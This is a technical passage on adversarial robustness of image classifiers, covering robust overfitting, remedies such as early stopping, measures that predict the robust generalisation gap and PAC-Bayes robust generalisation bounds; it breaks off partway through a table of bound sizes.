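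These figures are all averages over classes. When the classes are equally common, the overall gap is the mean of the class gaps, so an average of 50 points could come from nine classes with gaps of 45 and one with a gap of 95. Under attack, the network would then classify at least 95% of the training images in that last class correctly, but at most 5% of the test images.

### Robust overfitting

Much of the robust test error at the end of training is already present halfway through. Rice and colleagues tracked a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 after each epoch, or pass through the training data. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error under ten-step PGD dropped to 43.2%. It then rose for the rest of training, while the robust training loss kept falling,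 and averaged 51.4% at the end.

Unless the training error also rose during this robust overfitting, the train-test gap grew by at least 8.2 points between the two checkpoints.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on every data set they tried. The table gives robust test error under PGD. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Data set | Norm and budget | Best checkpoint | End of training | Increase |
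|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
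| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, see below | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The networks were a version of ResNet-18 for most rows, a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The paper is inconsistent about the $\ell_2$ budget on ImageNet, which is 76/255 in the tables, 128/255 in the text and 3 in the appendix.

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training networks that another group had already trained. The $\ell_\infty$ network started with a robust error of 66.4% and improved slightly at some checkpoints before it deteriorated. Its robust error rose by 22.8 points from the best checkpoint, but this figure is rough because the error fluctuated so much between epochs. The increase from the starting point was 19.1 points.

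Clean accuracy is a poor indicator of robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, the clean test error fell from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, while the robust error rose by 8.2 points. A developer tracking only clean accuracy would have thought the network was still improving. On ImageNet, the clean error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5% for the $\ell_\infty$ network.

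Because the rise began soon after the first cut in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules on CIFAR-10. These smoothed the error curve but did not prevent overfitting, and the best checkpoint from each was worse than the best from the stepwise schedule. On SVHN, where they started with a lower learning rate, robust overfitting began before the first cut.

Rice and colleagues avoided overfitting with one short schedule. They trained a network on one-step attacks for 50 epochs, raising the learning rate and then lowering it to zero. Its final robust error was 53.22%, close to the 53.7% at the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. The network still overfitted if the schedule was too long and learned too little if it was too short, so the schedule worked as a form of early stopping.

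### Early stopping and other remedies

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on held-out images. Rice and colleagues compared it with five other remedies, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Two of these penalise large weights. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The fifth, a semi-supervised method, adds 500,000 unlabelled images and has an ordinary classifier label them.

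| Remedy | Error at the end | Error at the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with validation images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| $\ell_1$ weight penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| $\ell_2$ weight penalty | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Semi-supervised data | 47.1% | 40.2% |

For early stopping, the first figure is the error of the checkpoint selected using the validation images. No other remedy gave a lower error at the end of training. When early stopping was combined with a weight penalty, cutout or mixup, the best checkpoints were at most 0.4 points better than 46.7%, which is within sampling error on 10,000 images. Strong penalties could remove the overfitting, but only by preventing the network from fitting the data well.

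Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent progress in training methods. TRADES, which balances clean error against robust error, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers considered a substantial improvement over ordinary PGD training. That result came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and 20-step attack.

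Stopping early shrinks the train-test gap from both sides, because it lowers the test error and also leaves the training set less closely fitted.

### More data and larger networks

Extra data gave the largest improvement in the comparison above. The best checkpoint with semi-supervised data had a robust error of 40.2%, 6.5 points lower than with early stopping alone. But the test error varied widely from epoch to epoch even after the training error had settled, with a standard deviation of 4.32 points over the last five epochs. The average error at the end of training was no better than with early stopping alone, so the extra images helped only when combined with a good choice of checkpoint.

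Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy reached its maximum as the training set grew. More examples can therefore improve robustness even when the training set is already large enough for ordinary classification.

Larger networks also help. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image, although they learned well from clean images. The training loss under attack fell as the networks got larger. Rice and colleagues found that the lowest robust test error reached during training kept falling as they widened a residual network. At every width, however, the robust test error at the end of training was well above this minimum.

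Longer training raised the robust test error and a larger network lowered it, although both make it easier to fit the training set. The effect of size on the gap is less certain. If a wider network lowers the training error by more than the test error, the gap grows even though the network is more robust.

Newer methods have made the gap much smaller than 50 points. Luo and colleagues reported a gap of 2.86 points in 2026. Their network still failed on about 45% of test images under AutoAttack, so most of the robust error can remain after the gap has almost closed.

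### Predicting the gap

A measurement on the training set that predicted the gap would remove the need for held-out images and might explain why the gap arises. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested many such measurements on 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks. They varied the architecture, training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The budget was 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and they measured robustness with ten-step PGD. The gaps ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks withstood the attack on every training image, but none of these classified more than 65% of the test images correctly under attack, so their gaps were at least 35 points.

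The study compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is based on pairs of networks. The measure and the gap order a pair the same way if the network with the higher value of the measure also has the larger gap. $\tau$ ranges from $-1$, when the two orders agree for no pairs, to $1$, when they agree for all of them. A value of 0.79 means that they agree for about 89.5% of pairs.

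The table's middle column compares all the networks. The last column compares only networks whose average cross-entropy on attacked training images falls in the same 0.1-wide range.

| Measure on the training set | All networks | Similar cross-entropy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability margin under attack | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Cross-entropy under attack | −0.78 | −0.12 |
| Input gradient norm, clean images | −0.42 | −0.35 |
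| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Sharpness, clean images | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Boundary thickness | −0.02 | 0.06 |

#### The margin

The probability margin, which is computed from predicted probabilities instead of scores, was the best predictor overall. Networks with larger margins on attacked training images had larger gaps, the opposite of what one might expect. Kim and colleagues describe the correlation for margins as negative in their summary of findings, but the negative sign in their table belongs to cross-entropy, which falls as the margin grows.

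Most of this correlation probably comes from the definition of the gap. Suppose two networks both fail on 50% of test images under attack, but one fails on 5% of training images and the other on 40%. The first has a gap of 45 points and the second a gap of 10. The first will tend to have larger margins on the training images because it gets more of them right. The measure then predicts the training term of the gap but is of little use for predicting the test term. When Kim and colleagues compared networks with similar cross-entropy under attack, the correlation for the probability margin fell from 0.79 to 0.13.

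This result doesn't contradict margin theory, because the bounds compare the margin with the size of the weights, while Kim and colleagues averaged unnormalised probability margins. Bartlett and colleagues had already found that raw margins could be similar for true and random labels.

Their data suggest a limit to how closely a network should fit attacked images. The networks with high robust test accuracy had an average training cross-entropy between 0.5 and 1.0 under attack, which means they typically assigned a probability of only 37% to 61% to the true class of attacked training images.

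#### Gradients and weights

The input gradient norm measures how steeply the loss changes with the input. Among networks with similar cross-entropy, it had the strongest correlation with the gap, at −0.35, so networks with steeper losses tended to have smaller gaps. A penalty on the gradient may still improve robust test accuracy, but a lower gradient norm does not by itself indicate a smaller gap.

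Weight norms correlated more strongly with the gap within a single architecture. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The logarithm of the product of these norms was roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for a wide residual network, so comparing the two mostly reflects their architectures. When Kim and colleagues fixed the architecture, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.37. The product of spectral norms, which appears in the norm-based bounds, did not correlate strongly with the gap under any condition they tested.

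Boundary thickness, an extension of the margin that uses adversarial examples, correlated well with the gap only among networks with ordinary adversarial training. An earlier study of such networks had supported the measure, but the correlation disappeared when Kim and colleagues added networks trained with TRADES or MART, two variants of adversarial training.

Kim and colleagues then checked the measures on more than 100 public models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including transformers and models trained on generated images. The probability margin, cross-entropy and the input gradient norm remained useful on all three data sets, but they conclude that no measure estimates the gap perfectly. They trained and evaluated many of their own networks with ten-step PGD, so errors that this attack missed could have affected the measured gaps.

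#### The Weight-Curvature Index

Weight norms and curvature can be more informative together than separately. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, derive a combination from a PAC-Bayes bound, which adds random noise to the weights. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of the noise in layer $k$, and let $H_k$ be the Hessian of that layer, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss under attack with respect to its weights. The trace of $H_k$, the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the curvature of the loss. Up to constants, layer $k$ contributes

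$$\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2}+\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. More noise reduces the first term, the cost of moving the weights away from zero, but raises the second, the increase in loss that the noise causes. The best variance makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then $\sqrt{2/\lambda}\,\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$. Dropping the constant factor and adding up the layers gives the index:

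$$\mathrm{WCI}=\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)}$$

A layer with a squared norm of 100 and a trace of 4 contributes 20, as does a layer with a squared norm of 25 and a trace of 16. Curvature alone can change when we rescale the layers of a ReLU network without changing its function. The index also avoids this problem, because multiplying a layer by 10 in this way divides its trace by 100 and multiplies its squared norm by 100.

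Xu and Zhang report that the index correlates strongly with the robust generalisation gap during adversarial training, and that using it to adjust the learning rate improves robustness. The index is not itself an upper bound on the gap. In deriving it, they assume that training has settled near a minimum, where a quadratic approximation to the loss is accurate. They also omit one term of the original bound, arguing that it tends to shrink along with the curvature term.

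#### A different gap that grows with the budget

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) studies a "robust-empirical risk gap", which is easy to confuse with the quantities above. It is the largest average loss over all distributions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the training sample, minus the ordinary training loss. Both terms start from the same training examples, so the gap measures how much an adversary can raise the training loss. Unlike the train-test gap, it cannot fall as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger $\varepsilon$ only adds distributions to the set.

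### Testing the explanations

One explanation for the large gap is that robust classification needs more training data than ordinary classification. Schmidt and colleagues prove that it does for a simple data distribution. The experiments on SVHN subsets and the 6.5-point improvement from extra images also support this explanation. The need for more data could also explain why the best checkpoint of Rice and colleagues' wide residual network classified about 86% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly but only about 57% of attacked ones.

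A shortage of data doesn't explain the timing of robust overfitting, because the training set is the same at the best checkpoint and at the end. The shortage may leave the network with patterns to overfit, but something in the training process must determine when that happens. The number of images alone doesn't predict how much robust error will rise either. Networks trained on ImageNet had the largest increases, even though it is much larger than CIFAR-10. However, ImageNet also has more classes, and Rice and colleagues used a different training procedure for it.

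Another explanation attributes the gap to sharp minima, where a small change in the weights causes a large increase in the training loss. Kim and colleagues found little support for it. Sharpness had a correlation of only −0.07 with the gap, and a version that corrects for rescaling the weights had a correlation of 0.04. Among networks trained without early stopping that had a low loss under attack, the flatter ones had larger gaps. One flatness measure on attacked images had a correlation of 0.59 with the gap, but mainly because it separated robust networks from non-robust ones.

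A training method can improve robustness by discouraging sharp minima even if sharpness is a poor way to rank networks from different methods, so these correlations don't show that looking for flat minima is useless. Xu and Zhang's index is more promising than sharpness alone, but its correlation within training runs is weaker evidence than a comparison across hundreds of different settings would be.

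Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's objective. When they trained a ResNet-18 against an attacker that minimises the margin instead of maximising cross-entropy, the late rise in test error almost disappeared. Rice and colleagues had observed robust overfitting with PGD, one-step attacks and TRADES, which makes a weakness of one particular attack an unlikely cause. But all three use a smooth surrogate for the error count, so these results don't rule out a problem with surrogates in general.

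The attacker's objective accounts for much less of the error that was present before the late rise. Robey and colleagues trained two networks against attackers with different objectives, and at their best checkpoints both networks failed on about 56% of test images under APGD. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, more data reduced the error at the best checkpoint. Calculating how much of the remaining error belongs to the gap would also require the training error of both networks under APGD.

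## Bounds from the stability of the robust margin under weight changes

Measuring the gap requires testing each network, whereas a generalisation bound limits the error on new data using only the training set and the weights. The PAC-Bayes method gives such a bound if small random changes to the weights barely change the margins. A bound on the error under attack requires the robust margin to be stable in the same way, which is harder to prove because the adversary can respond to every change in the weights. Farnia and colleagues proved such a bound in 2018 under a strong assumption, which Xiao and colleagues removed in 2023.

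### The PAC-Bayes theorem

The theorem compares two probability distributions over weights. We must choose the first, the prior $P$, without looking at the training data. The second, the posterior $Q$, may depend on the data in any way. Write $R_\gamma(Q)$ and $\hat R_\gamma(Q)$ for the averages of the robust losses $R_\gamma(f_w)$ and $\hat R_\gamma(f_w)$ over weights drawn from $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ independent training examples, every $Q$ satisfies

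$$R_\gamma(Q)\le\hat R_\gamma(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $Q=P$ and grows as training moves $Q$ away from the prior. Sun and Lin prove the theorem in three steps:

1. Fix the weights $w$ and let $g(w)=R_\gamma(f_w)-\hat R_\gamma(f_w)$. The training loss is an average of $m$ independent zeros and ones, so by Hoeffding's inequality $g(w)$ is rarely far from zero. More precisely, the average of $e^{2(m-1)g(w)^2}$ over all possible training sets is at most $2m$.
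2. The limit of $2m$ still holds if we also average over weights drawn from $P$, because $P$ does not depend on the training set. By Markov's inequality, the average over $P$ alone is then at most $2m/\delta$, except on a share $\delta$ of training sets.
3. For any function $F$ of the weights and any $Q$, the average of $F$ under $Q$ is at most $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^F$ under $P$. Put $F=2(m-1)g^2$. Since the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, rearranging gives the theorem.

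$Q$ may depend on the data because the inequality in step 3 holds for all $Q$ at once. The proof uses little about robustness. It needs each example to contribute zero or one to the loss, and these contributions to be independent for fixed weights, so it would work equally well for the loss against one particular attack. The choice of attack set starts to matter when we move from random weights to a single trained network.

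### From random weights to one trained network

Let $Q$ be the distribution of $w+u$, where $w$ is the trained weights and $u$ is random noise. Suppose that the noise usually moves the robust margins by less than half the threshold:

$$\Pr_u\Big(\max_{i,j,x}\big|RM(f_{w+u}(x),i,j)-RM(f_w(x),i,j)\big|<\frac\gamma2\Big)\ge\frac12$$

Discard the noise that breaks this limit, and call the remaining distribution $\tilde Q$. Every pairwise robust margin moves by less than $\gamma/2$ under $\tilde Q$. So does the robust margin for the true class, because it is the smallest of its pairwise robust margins. This gives

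$$R_0(f_w)\ \le\ R_{\gamma/2}(\tilde Q)\ \le\ \hat R_{\gamma/2}(\tilde Q)+c\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma(f_w)+c$$

where $c$ is the square root in the theorem with $\tilde Q$ in place of $Q$. The first and last inequalities each use up $\gamma/2$, as in the clean case. With $\gamma=1$, for example, a new input with a robust margin of −0.1 under the trained weights has one below 0.4 under all the remaining noise, so it counts as an error at threshold 0.5. A training example with a robust margin of 0.45 under noisy weights has one below 0.95 under the trained weights, so it counts at threshold 1.

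Discarding noise makes the KL term larger. If a share $Z$ of the noise remains, the divergence rises to at most $(\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln 2)/Z$, which is $2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+2\ln2$ when $Z=\frac12$. The value of one half is a convenience. Keeping only a tenth of the noise would also work, but it could multiply the divergence by ten. With one half, Sun and Lin obtain

$$R_0(f_w)\le\hat R_\gamma(f_w)+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(8m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}$$

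Increasing the noise variance reduces the divergence, so we next need to find how much noise the robust margin can tolerate.

### The worst input moves with the weights

Changing the weights doesn't change a clean input, but under attack the worst input for the noisy network can be far from the worst input for the trained one. Farnia and colleagues compared the trained network's scores at its own adversarial example with the noisy network's scores at a different adversarial example. The difference between these scores includes the effect of changing the input, which can be large even for a tiny change in the weights, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

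Their solution for the fast gradient method (FGM) is to assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has a length of at least $\kappa>0$ everywhere near the data. The reason for this assumption is that FGM moves the input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient. If two gradients $g$ and $g'$ both have length at least $\kappa$, then

$$\varepsilon\left\|\frac{g}{\|g\|}-\frac{g'}{\|g'\|}\right\|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\|g-g'\|$$

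so a small change in the gradient cannot move the attacked input very far. In the one-dimensional example, the slope changed from 0.01 to −0.01 and the budget was 1. With $\kappa=0.01$, the limit is $0.02/0.01=2$, which is exactly how far the attacked input jumped.

The assumption adds an extra term to the bound. As Xiao and colleagues restate it, the term for a network with $d$ layers is

$$C=\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2\Big)$$

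where $\|W_i\|_2$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$. For three layers with spectral norm 2 and a budget of 0.5, $C=0.5\times8\times14/\kappa=56/\kappa$. That is 56 when $\kappa=1$ and 56,000 when $\kappa=0.001$. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, $C$ and the whole bound grow without limit.

The two restatements of the theorem differ only in the factor that multiplies the complexity under the square root, which is $1+C$ in Xiao and colleagues' version and $(1+C)^2$ in *S2O*. The PAC-Bayes argument leads to the square, because the KL term grows with the square of the factor by which noise moves the margin. With the square, the bound grows in proportion to $1/\kappa$ rather than $1/\sqrt\kappa$.

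Trained networks are unlikely to satisfy the assumption with a useful $\kappa$. If the leads of the true class are $L$-Lipschitz, the gradient of cross-entropy has length at most $(1-p)L$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the true class. With $L=10$ and $p=0.999$, this bound is 0.01. So the better a network fits an example, the smaller $\kappa$ has to be. If the loss has a smooth minimum or maximum anywhere in the region, the gradient there is zero and the assumption fails for every positive $\kappa$.

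### The key lemma

Xiao and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the two smallest margins directly, without asking how far apart the two worst inputs are. Let $g$ and $g'$ be two functions on the same set $A$, with minimums at $x_1$ and $x_2$. The lemma says that

$$\Big|\min_A g-\min_A g'\Big|\le\max\Big(|g(x_1)-g'(x_1)|,\ |g(x_2)-g'(x_2)|\Big)$$

To prove it, suppose first that $\min g\ge\min g'$. Since $x_1$ minimises $g$ over a set that contains $x_2$, we have $g(x_1)\le g(x_2)$, and therefore

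$$0\le g(x_1)-g'(x_2)\le g(x_2)-g'(x_2)$$

If $\min g'$ is the larger, the same argument with the roles reversed gives a limit of $g'(x_1)-g(x_1)$.

For example, let the attack set contain three inputs with the following margins:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Noisy weights | 0.62 | 0.48 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| Size of the change | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

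The noise changes which input is the worst, but the smallest margin changes by only 0.02. The lemma limits this change to at most 0.12. The argument holds even if inputs 1 and 2 are at opposite ends of the ball.

The lemma, applied with $g$ and $g'$ as the pairwise margins of the trained and noisy networks, reduces the robust problem to the clean one. If noise changes the clean pairwise margin by at most $a$ at every input in the ball, it also changes the pairwise robust margin by at most $a$.

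### From layer norms to the bound

It remains to find $a$ for a ReLU network. Let $U_i$ be the noise in layer $i$, and suppose that $\|U_i\|_2\le\|W_i\|_2/d$. Follow an input of length at most $B+\varepsilon$ through both networks. At each layer, the difference between the two networks changes in two ways. The noisy layer stretches the difference that has already built up, by a factor of at most $(1+1/d)\|W_i\|_2$. The noise $U_i$ also adds a new difference, equal to at most $\|U_i\|_2$ times the size of the signal that reaches the layer. Since $(1+1/d)^d$ is never more than $e\approx2.718$, the total change in the scores is at most $e$ times a sum over layers. A pairwise margin contains two scores, so

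$$|RM(f_{w+u}(x),i,j)-RM(f_w(x),i,j)|\le2e(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{k=1}^d\|W_k\|_2\sum_{k=1}^d\frac{\|U_k\|_2}{\|W_k\|_2}$$

This limit is strict. Suppose $B+\varepsilon=10$ and each of three layers has a spectral norm of 2. The right side is then about 435 times the sum of the relative changes. To keep the robust margin from moving by more than 0.5, each layer's noise must have a spectral norm less than about 0.04% of the layer's own. The calculation assumes that every layer stretches both the signal and the accumulated difference by the largest possible factor, which is usually very pessimistic.

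The proof adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight. With probability at least one half, the noise in every layer has spectral norm at most $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$, where $h$ is the largest number of units in a layer. Xiao and colleagues choose $\sigma$ so that the robust margins move by at most $\gamma/2$ when this bound holds. The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same variance, so the divergence is $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

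The prior must not depend on the trained weights, but this choice of $\sigma$ does. The proof therefore uses the rescaling described earlier to give all layers the same spectral norm, then fixes a prior for each of several possible values of that norm and applies the theorem to all of them. By the formula in Sun and Lin, a 19-layer network with 50,000 training examples needs only four values, so this step adds almost nothing to the bound.

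Substituting $\sigma$ into the divergence gives the main result. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, all weights $w$ satisfy

$$R_0(f_w)-\hat R_\gamma(f_w)\le O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2\,d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi(f_w)+\ln(dm/\delta)}{\gamma^2m}}\right)$$

$$\Phi(f_w)=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^d\|W_k\|_2\Big)^2\,\sum_{k=1}^d\Big(\frac{\|W_k\|_F}{\|W_k\|_2}\Big)^2$$

The symbols are:

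- $m$, the number of training examples, and $\delta$, the allowed probability that the bound fails.
- $d$, the number of layers, and $h$, the largest number of units in a layer.
- $B$, the largest $\ell_2$ norm of a clean input, and $\varepsilon$, the $\ell_2$ budget.
- $\gamma$, the threshold that training examples have to clear.
- $\|W_i\|_2$ and $\|W_i\|_F$, the spectral and Frobenius norms of layer $i$.
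- $\Phi$, the spectral complexity.

The $O$ hides a constant factor. Up to such constants, the bound depends on $(B+\varepsilon)^2\Phi/(\gamma^2m)$ once the architecture is fixed.

The product in $\Phi$ limits how much the network can amplify an input. Each squared ratio in the sum lies between 1 and the rank of the matrix, and it is small when a layer acts mainly in a few directions. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2 and a Frobenius norm of 6, each squared ratio is 9. Three layers then give $\Phi=4^3\times27=1{,}728$, and ten layers give about 94 million.

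The attack enters the formula explicitly only through the factor $B+\varepsilon$, and at $\varepsilon=0$ the formula becomes the clean bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. For images, the attack changes this factor little. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 can have an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 55.4, and a change of 8/255 in every value has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, so the attack raises the factor by about 3%.

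### Attack sets that depend on the weights

The key lemma compares two minimums over the same set. If the trained and noisy networks have different attack sets, $A_w(x)$ and $A_{w+u}(x)$, the proof requires each network's worst input to lie in the other network's set. This always holds for a fixed ball, since both networks share it.

This is why the proof by Sun and Lin covers the set of all graphs within their limits but not every set that an algorithm might return. They do not state the condition, so this is a reading of the proof, but it can be checked against the table above. Suppose that an algorithm returns only input 1 for the trained weights and only input 3 for the noisy ones. The robust margin then changes by 0.60, from 0.50 to 1.10, although the margin at any fixed input changes by at most 0.12. So the perturbation bound can fail under their general definition, which lets the attack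 set be any algorithm's output. Their theorems could still be true for such sets, but their proof does not show this.

A bound over the full ball still applies to any attack that stays inside it, because $R_0^{\text{adv}}\le R_0$. But the bound's training term, $\hat R_\gamma$, is also defined over the full ball, and an attack that misses small margins gives too low an estimate of it. The bound is no longer guaranteed to hold if that estimate replaces $\hat R_\gamma$.

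We can repair this in two ways. We can count every training example that lacks a certificate above $\gamma$, which gives an upper bound on $\hat R_\gamma$. Or, if the attack always gets within $t$ of the smallest margin, we can use its results at a higher threshold, because $\hat R_\gamma\le\hat R^{\text{adv}}_{\gamma+t}$. By the inequality derived earlier, an attack that exactly maximised cross-entropy over the ball would have $t=\log9\approx2.20$ with ten classes, but real attacks on deep networks have no proven value of $t$.

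### Other constraints and architectures

The key lemma holds for any fixed set, so Xiao and colleagues can cover general constraints by replacing $B+\varepsilon$ with $D$, the largest norm of an altered input. The complexity term for the image shifts described earlier is therefore the same as for clean images. A harder attack can still raise $\hat R_\gamma$, and so raise the bound on $R_0$.

For other $\ell_p$ norms, with $B$ and $\varepsilon$ both measured in that norm, the factor becomes $\max(1,\,n^{1/2-1/p})(B+\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of input values. Under $\ell_\infty$ it is $\sqrt n\,(B+\varepsilon)$, or about 57 for CIFAR-10 images at the usual budget.

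#### Residual networks

A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, so a layer can stretch its input by a factor of up to $\|W_i\|_2+1$. Xiao and colleagues show, for a simplified residual network, that the bound keeps its form if this sum replaces $\|W_i\|_2$ everywhere in $\Phi$. For ten layers whose weight matrices each have spectral norm 1, this makes the main term 512 times larger than for an ordinary network with the same matrices. Researchers usually choose residual networks for robust image classification, so the bound is especially loose for the networks they would most like to apply it to.

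#### Graph networks

Sun and Lin prove a bound for graph convolutional networks that has the same form as the one for feedforward networks and improves on earlier theory for clean graphs. A 2020 bound by Liao and colleagues contains the factor $q^{(l-1)/2}$, where $q$ is the largest number of neighbours of any node and $l$ is the number of layers. With ten neighbours and five layers, this factor is 100. Sun and Lin remove it by using the spectral norm of the matrix that mixes neighbouring nodes, which is at most 1 for these networks.

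Message passing networks are harder to handle because they feed the original node features back in at every layer. We therefore cannot rescale their layers to a common norm without changing the output. When $\tau$, a measure of how much one layer can amplify its input, differs from 1, the bound by Sun and Lin contains

$$\max\big(\zeta^{-1},\,\xi^{1/l}\big)^{2l+2}$$

under the square root, where $\zeta$ is the smallest spectral norm of any weight matrix and $\xi$ measures amplification through the whole network. A layer that does almost nothing can make this enormous. With five layers and $\zeta=0.1$, the factor is at least $10^{12}$, which makes the bound at least a million times larger.

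In June 2026, Liang and colleagues proposed improving the bound by removing $\zeta^{-1}$ and replacing the factor $h\ln(lh)$ with the number of classes $K$. For five layers of 512 units and ten classes, replacing the factor reduces it from about 4,000 to 10, which makes the main term about 20 times smaller.

The second improvement comes from varying the noise by direction. The network has only $K$ scores, so for a given graph, small changes to one weight matrix can affect the scores along at most $K$ independent directions in weight space. Liang and colleagues put little noise in those directions and more in the others, which keeps the scores stable and reduces the KL term.

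The published lemmas leave two questions about this argument. First, they equate the change in the scores with a linear function of the noise, which is exact only if the scores are linear in all the weights together. Even for two layers with one weight each, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, the change includes the term $u_2u_1x$, which the linear formula omits.

The second question is whether the same noise works for every graph. The sensitive directions depend on the graph, and the lemma on robust margins considers one graph at a time, but the step from random weights to one network needs a limit that holds for all inputs at once. The limit for all inputs can be much larger than the limit for one. For example, adding independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the weights of a linear image classifier with ten classes and 3,072 input values typically moves the score vector of a fixed input of length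 1 by about $3.2\sigma$. The same noise moves the score vector of the length-1 input it affects most by about $59\sigma$. The first figure depends mainly on the number of classes and the second on the number of input values. Until a proof settles both questions, the bound with the hidden width is safer.

### Using the bounds in training

Training can change only the weights and the robust margins in these bounds. This suggests adding a penalty to adversarial training to make the bound smaller.

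One candidate is the trace of the Hessian, the curvature measure in Xu and Zhang's index. If $\ell(w)$ is the training loss under attack and $u$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, then for small noise

$$\mathbb E_u[\ell(w+u)]\approx\ell(w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. The first derivatives drop out because the noise averages to zero. With $\sigma=0.1$, a trace of 50 adds 0.25 to the average loss and a trace of 2 adds 0.01. Penalising the trace together with the squared norm of the weights therefore reduces an approximate PAC-Bayes bound on the surrogate loss. It does not directly reduce a bound on the robust error. The improvement that Xu and Zhang reported came from adjusting the learning rate, not from penalising the trace directly.

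*S2O* (March 2026) instead starts from correlated noise, with correlation matrix $R_l$ in layer $l$. Its bound adds the term $-\sum_l\ln\det R_l$ and multiplies the complexity by a factor that grows with the correlations between rows and between columns of the noise. Both are small when the determinants are large and the spectral norms of the row and column matrices are small.

The next step is to estimate these correlations for a trained network. A Laplace approximation treats the weights as Gaussian, with the inverse of the Hessian as their covariance. For a layer with about 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, too many to store, so *S2O* approximates it as a Kronecker product of two matrices with a million entries each. One describes the activations entering the layer, and the other describes the curvature of the loss at its output. The training penalty uses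 only the first matrix, computed on both clean and attacked images. *S2O* inverts this matrix, rescales the inverse so that its diagonal entries are 1, and sums the squared entries. For two units, the penalty is 3.62 if the off-diagonal entry of the rescaled inverse is 0.9, and 2 if it is zero.

The paper reports that the method improves robustness and generalisation, whether used alone or combined with other forms of adversarial training. Its experiments include convolutional networks and vision transformers.

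The theorem gives weaker support for the method than the paper suggests, so whether the method works has to be judged from the experiments. Every noise entry has the same variance, so $\det R_l$ is at most 1 and reaches 1 when the entries are uncorrelated. The row and column norms are also smallest in that case. But the noise is part of the proof, so for any trained network we can choose uncorrelated noise and get the smallest value of the bound without changing the training. A penalty on estimated correlations therefore doesn't improve the best guarantee this theorem can give, unless it also changes the weight norms or the margins.

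### The size of the bounds

Xiao and colleagues calculated the clean and robust bounds for the VGG networks whose gaps they measured:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean bound, ordinary training | $1.33\times10^4$ | $1.34\times10^9$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
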